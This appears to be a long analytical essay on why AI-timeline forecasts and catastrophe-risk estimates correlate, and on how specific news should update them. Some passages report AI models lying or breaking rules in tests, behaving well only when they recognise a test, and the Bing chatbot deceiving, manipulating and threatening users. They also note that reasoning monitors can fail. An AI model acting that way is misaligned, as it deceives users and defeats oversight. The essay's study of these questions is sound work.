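Clarke then surveyed 91 users of two online forums about whom they deferred to most on timelines. *Deference on AI timelines* (2023) reports that respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Next came Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky. The survey's organisers grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky together because their views rested on similar assumptions. The respondents were volunteers. Some may have been embarrassed to admit that they had no view of their own, so the real amount of deference could be higher.

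A survey is less informative than its size suggests when respondents copy their answers from the same people. If the 59 attendees surveyed at the 2026 safety summit had copied both their AI timelines and their estimates of catastrophe from ten thinkers, the confidence interval for the correlation of −0.25 between the two would run from about −0.76 to 0.45.

Copying produces a link only if people take both estimates from the same source. Someone who took a date from Cotra's 2020 report (a median of 2052) and a risk estimate from Yudkowsky would combine a fairly long timeline with near-certain catastrophe. Even if everyone else copied both beliefs, copying would explain how the pair spread but not why the first person held both.

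Ben Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, argued against giving Yudkowsky's estimates special weight. Yudkowsky had written an essay implying that the best humanity could hope for was to "die with dignity", and Garfinkel worried that newcomers were adopting this view out of respect for its author. In Garfinkel's view, Yudkowsky deserves no more deference than any other clever person who has thought about AI for a long time, because several of his earlier predictions were dramatic and overconfident:

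- In 1999, aged about 20, he expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest, and human extinction as the default result.
- In 2001 he apparently expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In the 2008 debate with Hanson he thought it plausible that a self-improving AI could multiply economic output by 10²⁰ in little more than a week.

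Garfinkel calls these examples cherry-picked and accepts that a full review would look better. Critics replied that anyone who does pioneering work will make some bad predictions, and that Yudkowsky had identified the problem long before most people took it seriously. Noticing the problem early is a good reason to study his arguments but a weaker reason to adopt his probability estimate, since the first person to notice a danger can still overestimate it.

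The nanotechnology prediction also paired a short timeline with a high estimate of catastrophe, but it was about a different technology, so no belief about scaling or AI's goals could have produced the pairing. This suggests that a general way of thinking about new technology can produce it, although one prediction by a 20-year-old is weak evidence.

### Who joins and who answers

People worried about AI are more likely to join the field, but whether this creates a link between timelines and risk estimates depends on why they join. The table below starts with 400 imaginary people whose timelines and risk estimates are unrelated.

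| View | People | Join if either belief is reason enough | Join mostly if they hold both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI soon, high risk | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| AGI soon, low risk | 100 | 20 | 3 |
| AGI late, high risk | 100 | 20 | 3 |
| AGI late, low risk | 100 | 2 | 2 |

If either belief is reason enough to join the field, 60% of the members who expect AGI soon think the risk is high, compared with 91% of those who expect it late. If people mostly join when they hold both beliefs, the figures are 91% for those who expect AGI soon and 60% for those who expect it late. Selection can therefore create, hide or reverse a link between the two beliefs among members of the field.

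Surveys add a second selection effect, because researchers choose whether to respond. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to its 2023 survey, and 2,778 (about 14%) took part. Half of them put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich read the questions and declined to answer because many were written from the perspective of people who fear existential risk. In some questions, respondents were asked to assume that machines able to outperform people at every task will eventually exist. Another researcher, Tim van Erven, regretted taking part.

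If many people like Dietterich decline, the survey will overstate how worried researchers are on average. It may also understate the link, because it misses people with long timelines and low risk estimates.

### One sense of doom

Heninger suggested that people might answer many questions about AI from a single "general factor of doom", and listed nine questions to which this might apply:

1. When will someone develop AGI?
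2. How abrupt will the takeoff be?
3. Would a system of ethics slightly different from a good one be nearly as good, or much worse?
4. How hard is it to teach an AI a system of values?
5. How hard is it to make an AGI corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction?
6. Will simple failures of alignment come before catastrophic ones?
7. How likely is extinction if nobody solves the alignment problem?
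8. How hard is it to design good governance for AI research?
9. How hard is it to put that governance into practice and enforce it?

Heninger's impression was that many people's answers are correlated. Some pairs of answers should be, but it would be surprising if all nine were. The halo effect is a similar bias, in which one good or bad belief about a person influences unrelated judgements about them. Heninger thinks the general factor of doom feels less emotional than the halo effect, because people can give detailed arguments for each gloomy answer.

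Richard Korzekwa partly defended such people, arguing that one belief, that "AGI is an attractor state", can properly lead to several gloomy answers. On this view, current research will by default lead to AGI with little warning. AGI would then come soon and takeoff would be fast. Researchers would struggle to solve alignment in time, a first failure would be very damaging, and governments would find it hard to coordinate.

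The same belief doesn't explain why people also think that institutions couldn't coordinate even with plenty of warning, or that nobody could steer the world much without a superintelligence. A broader belief that it is hard to align anything, whether AIs, institutions or civilisations, would explain some of this. Korzekwa gave both beliefs some credence but doubted the overall case for strong correlations.

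Kokotajlo went further and argued that timelines, takeoff speeds and risk estimates *ought* to be strongly correlated, and was surprised that they weren't more strongly correlated already. He reasoned that if AGI is easy to build, it comes sooner and the jump to far more capable systems is faster, which both leave people less time to prepare, react and correct mistakes. He accepted Christiano's point that a slow takeoff can bring AGI forward, but thought the difficulty of building AGI mattered more. For the other views Korzekwa had questioned, he agreed that the correlations should be only mild, and wanted someone to measure them to see how biased people are.

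A correlation between timelines and risk is poor evidence of a general factor of doom, because even critics of the idea expect that correlation. A correlation between timelines and, for example, the competence of institutions would be much better evidence. At least some very worried people are not gloomy about everything. One reader who answered all nine questions put the chance of extinction above 90% if alignment remains unsolved, but didn't expect teaching values to an AGI to be hard and thought good governance would be fairly easy to design.

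### Familiar arguments

People can also reach the same conclusions without copying anyone if they read the same texts. Suppose four good arguments that AI is dangerous should each multiply a reader's odds by 1.5, and four equally good ones that it isn't should each divide them by 1.5. Someone who starts at 50% and reads all eight will stay there, but someone who reads only the first four will end at about 84%. The second reader has judged each argument correctly but overlooked that somebody chose which ones they would see. A commenter on Clarke's post similarly argued that people who think they are updating on technical reasons may really be deferring to whoever selected those reasons.

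Texts such as *AI 2027* present an early date and a catastrophe in one story, so they can pass on both beliefs at once.

Field found that experts who knew AI safety terms were more concerned. "Scalable oversight" means ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among experts familiar with that term, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off AIs that misbehave, compared with 41% of the others. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Experts more familiar with that term tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation.

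Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. But worried people are more likely to look for those arguments, and knowing the vocabulary is partly a sign of belonging to the community. For example, one of the four safety terms in the survey, "coherent extrapolated volition", comes from an essay by Yudkowsky, and only 8% of respondents knew it well or fairly well.

Random assignment can separate these explanations. When Field randomly assigned short passages to experts, the change in their concern was small enough to be due to chance. But the passages took under five minutes to read, so the experiment was a weak test of what years of reading might do.

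### Sceptics and companies

The same mathematics applies to a community in which everyone dismisses the risk. A third of the experts in Field's survey had never heard of the AI alignment problem or had only heard the name. A young researcher in such a community may therefore be hearing the opinions of people who haven't examined the risk, and a hundred such opinions may again provide only as much evidence as two. Safety researchers, for their part, knew slightly less than other experts about some standard machine learning concepts.

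Communities can also push their members away from outsiders' views. Another commenter on Clarke's post called this "anti-deference". If Gary Marcus says that deep learning can't lead to AGI, people who don't take Marcus seriously may respond by expecting AGI sooner. Sceptics can react against Yudkowsky in the same way.

Private motives can also work against worry. One forecaster who examined their own doubts about AI risk found that they had been discounting everyone who was worried. They discounted AI experts because the conclusion made the experts' work seem important, and non-experts because they didn't know enough. The forecaster also wanted children, and found it hard to accept that AI might be the most likely reason for them to die young.

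Critics of the AI Impacts survey also pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that her colleagues' views were more varied than people think, and that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI causing extinction.

AI companies have a financial reason to persuade investors that AGI is near and regulators that it is safe. If those incentives determined company leaders' beliefs, the leaders would combine short timelines with very low risk estimates, weakening the usual link. But *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have mentioned risks of roughly 10–25% while continuing to build AI as fast as before. Some critics suspect that talk of danger helps advertise how powerful the products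 are. A company leader's estimate is hard to use as evidence because nobody can tell how much incentives have changed it or in which direction.

### Telling a cascade from an argument

Cascades should be easy to break, because later followers add no evidence. In the example, one public piece of evidence as reliable as a single hunch would lower the probability from 75% to 57%, and people would start using their own hunches again. Yet *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in the 2022 forecasting tournament left the forecasts of both the specialists and the superforecasters roughly unchanged, despite incentives to share their best arguments. This counts against a pure information cascade. It doesn't rule out social influence, because pressure to conform gets stronger as a group grows. Many participants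 had probably also heard the main arguments before.

The smaller project that paired sceptics with concerned experts gives more direct evidence of social influence. Both groups said they would learn a lot if their own peers changed their minds by 2030. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* suggests this is more likely to be because people expect their peers to have learned something new than because they want to fit in, though the project couldn't separate the two. Even if the first explanation is right, peers' changed views are a good guide only if the peers reach them independently. The concerned group was recruited through referrals from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and from the wider effective altruism community, so its members may have had many of the same sources.

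A better test would use questions with no logical connection to each other. Heninger's examples for climate experts include how much the Asian monsoon would weaken with 1°C of warming and how much carbon dioxide the United States will emit in 2040. A survey of AI researchers could include those alongside the nine questions about AI. If people with short AI timelines also gave gloomier answers about the monsoon, mood would be the most likely explanation. Since people disagree about which questions are connected, optimists and pessimists should agree on which pairs are unconnected before anyone sees the answers.

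This test would detect mood but could miss copying, because a community might share a view about AGI but not about the monsoon. To detect copying, researchers need estimates that people made before talking to each other. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that a group can do better if the first several people choose without seeing one another's choices. If eleven people in the example wrote down their hunches privately, the majority would be right 92% of the time, compared with 75% for the cascade. If people must speak in turn, the best-informed should speak last.

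A forecaster can also keep two sets of estimates, one based on their own reasoning and one adjusted for other people's views. One forecaster with short timelines already publishes figures close to the first kind to avoid deference cascades. The organisers of the next summit could collect both sets before circulating any memos, and ask each person whom they had deferred to. They could then check whether the link between timelines and risk appears in the first set or only in the second.

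## Which news about AI should change a risk estimate?

In the worked example, chip news and driver news changed the timeline by the same amount, but one called for about 1 extra point of risk and the other nearly 12. Real news is harder to sort, though most of it bears mainly on one of the beliefs below. A shorter timeline raises the risk by any near deadline even if conditional risk stays the same, so the last column gives the effect on conditional risk.

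| News | Belief it mainly bears on | Timeline | Risk if AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies get more money and chips | How much computation developers will have | Shorter | Slightly higher, because people have less time to prepare |
| AI solves famous problems whose answers a computer can check | How soon AI can automate research | Shorter | Higher, because AI may improve faster than people can correct it |
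| AI lies or breaks rules in tests | Whether AGI's goals will conflict with people's | Almost unchanged | Higher |
| Researchers find better ways to inspect and monitor AI | Whether people would notice bad goals in time | Almost unchanged | Lower |
| Governments restrict dangerous AI | How well institutions will respond | Slightly longer | Lower, unless a new danger prompted the restriction |

### More money and chips

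Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Dwarkesh Patel (no relation) in a 2026 interview that about a third of the computing power coming online that year was for OpenAI and Anthropic. Suppose we then learn that their share will be half. They would get 1.5 times as much new computing power as forecasters had assumed. If their computation was already growing fourfold each year, as in the earlier example, they would reach any given level about three and a half months sooner (log 1.5 ÷ log 4 is 0.29 years).

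If this raised someone's probability of early AGI by 5 percentage points, their risk estimate should rise by 0.2 points in the version of the worked example where early arrival adds little danger, and by 1.2 points in the version where it adds a lot.

Even chip news usually bears on more than when AGI will arrive. Investors may be spending more because they have seen results that the public hasn't, in which case the spending is indirect evidence that current methods work well. Extra chips would also let AI researchers run more experiments, which would strengthen the software feedback loop, and let developers run more copies of an AGI as soon as they had one. Someone who thinks the loop is limited mainly by chips should therefore respond more strongly to chip news than someone who thinks it is limited mainly by ideas.

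### The theorems of November 2026

Three days after Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Their formulas differ only in that the determinant subtracts some of the terms that the permanent adds. Computers can find the determinant of a large grid quickly. The proofs show that any method of computing the permanent with additions and multiplications needs a number of steps that grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

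Researchers had treated the conjecture as a warm-up for P ≠ NP, the claim that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports raising his confidence in P ≠ NP from 95% to 96% because of the new proofs. His confidence had been 97% until AI refuted a related conjecture. These are sensible small updates about mathematics. But AI found the new proofs, which is evidence about a separate question, how capable AI has become, and the surprise was much larger on that question.

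Jeremy Avigad (2026), in *The Future of Mathematics*, recalls telling audiences as recently as January that AI had not had a substantial impact on mathematics. Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Superforecasters, who knew that AI had solved one Millennium problem in September, gave a 10% chance that another would be solved by the end of the year. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) describes a dinner companion asking him whether the Riemann hypothesis would take AI several more years. He replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more, and woke up the next morning to news of the proof.

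People disagree about what the surprise means. Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams takes that possibility seriously but also describes another, in which AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle with tasks far from abstract areas like mathematics and coding, such as planning a wedding.

If the proofs came from an ability that applies to everything, AI should be improving about as fast at open-ended work as at proofs. The evidence for that so far is mixed at best. For example, the AI-written papers that Kapoor's team commissioned received low marks. The proofs are therefore strong evidence that AI can outdo people when a computer can check every step, but much weaker evidence about other work.

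Another result from the same day makes the boundary less clear. Three computer scientists published a faster method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. They wrote that AI had generated the main ideas and that they had checked and simplified the argument themselves. So AI can contribute ideas that people, rather than a proof checker, have to judge. People can still check such an argument far more conclusively than a business plan.

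Two companies proved VP ≠ VNP on the same day, and on a first reading, Aaronson thought their techniques looked similar. This is some evidence that neither company is far ahead, which makes it less likely that one project will suddenly leave all the others behind. But close rivals have more reason to race, so the overall effect on a risk estimate is unclear.

### What Patel's change of mind implies

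Dwarkesh Patel announced his shorter timeline on 13 November, a week before the Riemann proof. He was reacting to progress since 2023, when models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. By autumn 2026, AI had solved a Millennium problem in 88 hours. Toby Ord had objected that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel accepts that progress has been fastest where answers are easy to check, but replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without those abilities.

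This evidence supports one driver, the software feedback loop, because companies can test most AI research too. Patel expects the automated research to produce the abilities that AI still lacks. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says it is "totally wrong" to look at a system like GPT-6 and conclude that it can automate all white-collar work, because current models lack basic learning abilities.

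Evidence for the loop should raise a risk estimate much more than news about chips. In the earlier example of strong and weak loops, the risk of catastrophe was 34% if the loop was strong and 11.5% if it was weak. If news from mathematics raised someone's probability of a strong loop from 40% to 70%, their chance of early AGI would rise from 50% to 65%, and their risk estimate from 20.5% to about 27%. If news about chips had raised their chance of early AGI by the same 15 points, their risk estimate would have risen by less than 1 point.

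*On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt* gives a reason to raise the estimate further. Automated research would by default concentrate on what researchers can measure, which would worsen any existing problems. Efficiency is easier to check than trustworthiness, so AI that is superhuman only at checkable work will speed up the search for more capable systems more than the search for safe ones. In that respect, AI's new skill is more worrying if it is narrow than if it is general, because a general skill would help safety researchers too.

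Some safety work is easy to check, such as finding inputs that make a model misbehave, and AI will probably help with it. But whether a more capable successor can be trusted depends partly on situations that nobody can test in advance.

### Updates that people can foresee

Anyone who became much more worried after the November proofs should ask whether they had expected something like them. *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) describes people who become more worried about AI each time a better model comes out, even though they knew better models were coming. If they could foresee that the new model would worry them, they should have been more worried beforehand.

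His main example concerns GPT-6, which was years away when he wrote and which OpenAI has since released. Suppose someone is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". They would put the risk of doom at 50% if it is and at 10% if it isn't. Their risk estimate before the release should be:

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

But the same person might say 10% before the release, because GPT-6 still feels abstract, and then jump to 50% after using it. These answers are inconsistent. An 80% chance of moving to 50% implies an estimate of at least 40% before the release, even if the risk would be zero if GPT-6 disappointed.

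Carlsmith made this mistake himself. His earlier estimates of 65% for advanced AI by 2070 and 5% for catastrophe implied that he would put the chance of catastrophe at only about 8% once such systems arrived. He realised he would be much more worried than that, and soon more than doubled the 5% estimate.

There is a general limit on how much a piece of news can raise a risk estimate. The risk after the news can't be greater than the risk before it divided by the probability of the news:

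risk after the news ≤ risk before the news ÷ probability of the news

This holds because the probability of both the news and a catastrophe can't exceed the probability of a catastrophe. The table applies it to someone who starts with a risk estimate of 10%.

| News | Probability beforehand | Highest consistent risk estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves another Millennium problem by the end of 2026 | 10% (superforecasters) | 100% |
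| An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 | 62% (median expert) | 16% |
| A new model is as good as the trend predicted | 80% (invented) | 12.5% |

These are upper limits, and the right update is usually far smaller. The Riemann proof could have justified a big change in a superforecaster's risk estimate because it was so unexpected. Whether it did depends on how much more likely such a proof was in worlds that end in catastrophe than in worlds that don't. By contrast, the experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expect a serious AI accident or attack at some point. An expert who shares the median view and would triple their risk estimate after such an event should raise it now.

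Someone who needs a particular signal before worrying faces the same constraint. Carlsmith imagines a sceptic who puts the risk below 0.1% until a leading scientific journal publishes the argument for it. If the sceptic thinks there is a 10% chance that such a paper appears, and would then raise their estimate above 1%, their estimate should already be above 0.1%.

Forecasters can use this to decide in advance what should surprise them. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In the debate that Patel hosted, he predicted that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If that happens, many people will probably shorten their timelines, but Erdil shouldn't shorten his by much, because he already expected it. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, so an uneventful year would surprise him more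 than those advances would.

The direction of an update can still be predictable in some cases. Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace about a boat on a river. The passenger thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall there is big enough to be deadly, so the risk of death is 8%. A mile ahead, a sign will say "No waterfall" if there isn't one. The passenger should be 80% confident of seeing no sign, which would raise the estimated risk slightly, to 10%. Someone who thinks AGI is likely and probably safe can similarly expect to worry a little more as it gets closer. But if the passenger's estimate goes from 8% to 50%, either they have learned something about the size of the waterfall or one of those two estimates was wrong.

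The argument also depends on trusting one's later judgement. Someone afraid of flying knows that they will think a crash more likely once they are on the plane, but this is no reason to think it more likely now. Carlsmith trusts his future self about AI because he will have seen more evidence by then. He also thinks that if an old estimate turns out to have been careless, people should admit this and revise it, however inconsistent the change looks.

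The same limit applies to pessimists. Someone who puts the chance of doom at 99.99% must think there is at most a 1% chance that future evidence will ever lower it to 99%.

### How AI systems behave and whether people can check

Reports of AI systems lying, cheating or breaking rules in tests can change a risk estimate while barely affecting a timeline. The size of the change should depend on how often such behaviour would occur in a system even if its developers could easily fix it.

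Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone sees a 30% chance that AGI will have goals that conflict with people's. They put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it does and 2% if it doesn't, which gives 16.4% overall. They then learn that a current model lied in a test. They think this was 60% likely if AGI will have conflicting goals and 40% likely if it won't, since fixable flaws in training tasks also make models lie. Their probability of conflicting goals should rise to 39%, and their risk estimate to about 21%. If the model had been honest, the estimate would have fallen to about 13%.

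Lying is stronger evidence if it continues in newer models after developers have tried to stop it, because ordinary flaws explain it less well. If the person now thinks such persistence is 60% likely when AI is heading towards bad goals but only 20% likely otherwise, their risk estimate should rise from 16.4% to 29%.

Good behaviour can be harder to interpret than bad behaviour. A model that recognises a test might behave well whatever its goals are, and passing would then be almost no evidence of good goals. Dramatic behaviour can also be less informative than it looks. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot deceived, manipulated and threatened some users. Carlsmith didn't consider this the most worrying kind of misconduct, though he didn't count it as good news either.

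Evidence about oversight affects a different step in the argument. Better tools for inspecting a network's internal workings could help people notice bad goals before the system has much power, though they don't make such goals less common. If better tools halved the chance that an AGI with bad goals causes a catastrophe, from 50% to 25%, the risk in the example would fall from 16.4% to 8.9%. News that a tool has stopped working should raise the estimate. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, for example, helps only while the model does its important reasoning in writing.

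News about oversight can also slightly affect timelines, because companies may develop and sell more powerful systems sooner if they believe they can monitor them.

### Which news would move whom

The adversarial collaboration between sceptics and people concerned about AI gives some evidence of which news matters to forecasters. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the concerned group's estimates were most likely to change in response to questions about alignment and alignment research, and the sceptics' in response to questions about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Sceptics usually found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but would respond to real demonstrations of what the theory predicts. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities, which fill much of the news, would do little to change either group's estimates.

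To show how informative the better questions were, the researchers described two equally informative imaginary questions, each about an event with a 20% chance of happening.

| | Risk before | Risk if the event happens | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned participant | 25% | 6.2% | 29.7% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 3.37% | 0.41% |

It would take very good news, such as a convincing solution to part of the alignment problem, to cut the concerned participant's estimate by three-quarters, and bad news to raise the sceptic's.

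The difference makes sense if each group responds most to news about the step it is least sure of. The concerned participants mostly assumed that a sufficiently advanced AI could overpower people, so another display of ability would change their estimates little. Many sceptics doubted that an AI could do this. A sceptic who read that alignment is harder than expected might reasonably keep the same estimate, believing that an AI with bad goals still couldn't kill everyone.

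So the proofs of November 2026 may have had little effect on either group's view of extinction, even if both groups now expect AGI sooner. Only a new survey could show whether this is true, since the project ran in 2023.

### Government responses

In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Suppose an expert who shares that forecast puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% and thinks such a restriction would lower it to 8%. Their 10% must then be an average of 8% with a restriction and 12% without one, so they should raise their estimate if 2030 arrives without a restriction.

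On 12 June, shortly after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for all foreign nationals. The order didn't meet the survey's definition because the models were already public, but it does suggest that a government can act quickly against a particular model. Still, an export control limits who may use a system and does little to stop its developer from building the next one, so it should lower a risk estimate less than a safety rule would.

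A restriction may also be a sign of danger. Some forecasters who expected early action cited Anthropic's earlier decision to withhold a Mythos model as evidence that AI had already become dangerous. Someone who learns of a restriction therefore has to weigh the protection it gives against what officials may have seen that led them to impose it. A serious accident is similarly evidence of danger, but it may also reduce the risk, since some forecasters in the survey expected warning events to lead to protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

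### News that bears on several beliefs at once

Most news bears on several drivers, which is a problem for sorting it this way. METR's finding that AI has sped up Anthropic's research bears on the feedback loop, on how well current methods work and perhaps on how general AI's abilities are. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in their study. The events they asked about are probably correlated, but the researchers don't know how strongly, so they can't say how participants would respond to several together.

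Forecasters can handle this by listing combinations of beliefs instead of single beliefs. Suppose a company announces that its AI found most of the past year's improvements in training. The example below uses invented numbers and two drivers: whether the feedback loop is strong and whether AI's skill extends to open-ended work.

| Possible world | Probability before | Chance of the announcement | Risk of catastrophe | Probability after |
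|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong loop, general skill | 30% | 40% | 40% | 55% |
| Strong loop, narrow skill | 20% | 30% | 25% | 27% |
| Weak loop, general skill | 10% | 20% | 15% | 9% |
| Weak loop, narrow skill | 40% | 5% | 5% | 9% |

The last column is each probability multiplied by the chance of the announcement in that world, then divided by the sum of these products, 22%. The risk estimate rises from 20.5% to 30.5%.

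Taken separately, the evidence for a strong loop adds 8.6 points and the evidence for general skill adds 5.2. Their sum, 13.8 points, is nearly 40% too high because the two beliefs tend to be true together, so adding them counts part of the evidence twice.

A quicker check than making a table for every headline is to imagine that the news is true but a chip shortage delays AGI by ten years. The delay removes the extra worry that was about lost time, so any that remains comes from the drivers. Much of the extra worry from the Riemann proof would probably remain, because AI systems that can do such work would still exist after the delay, and it would still be unclear whether anyone can check their goals as reliably as Lean checks a proof.
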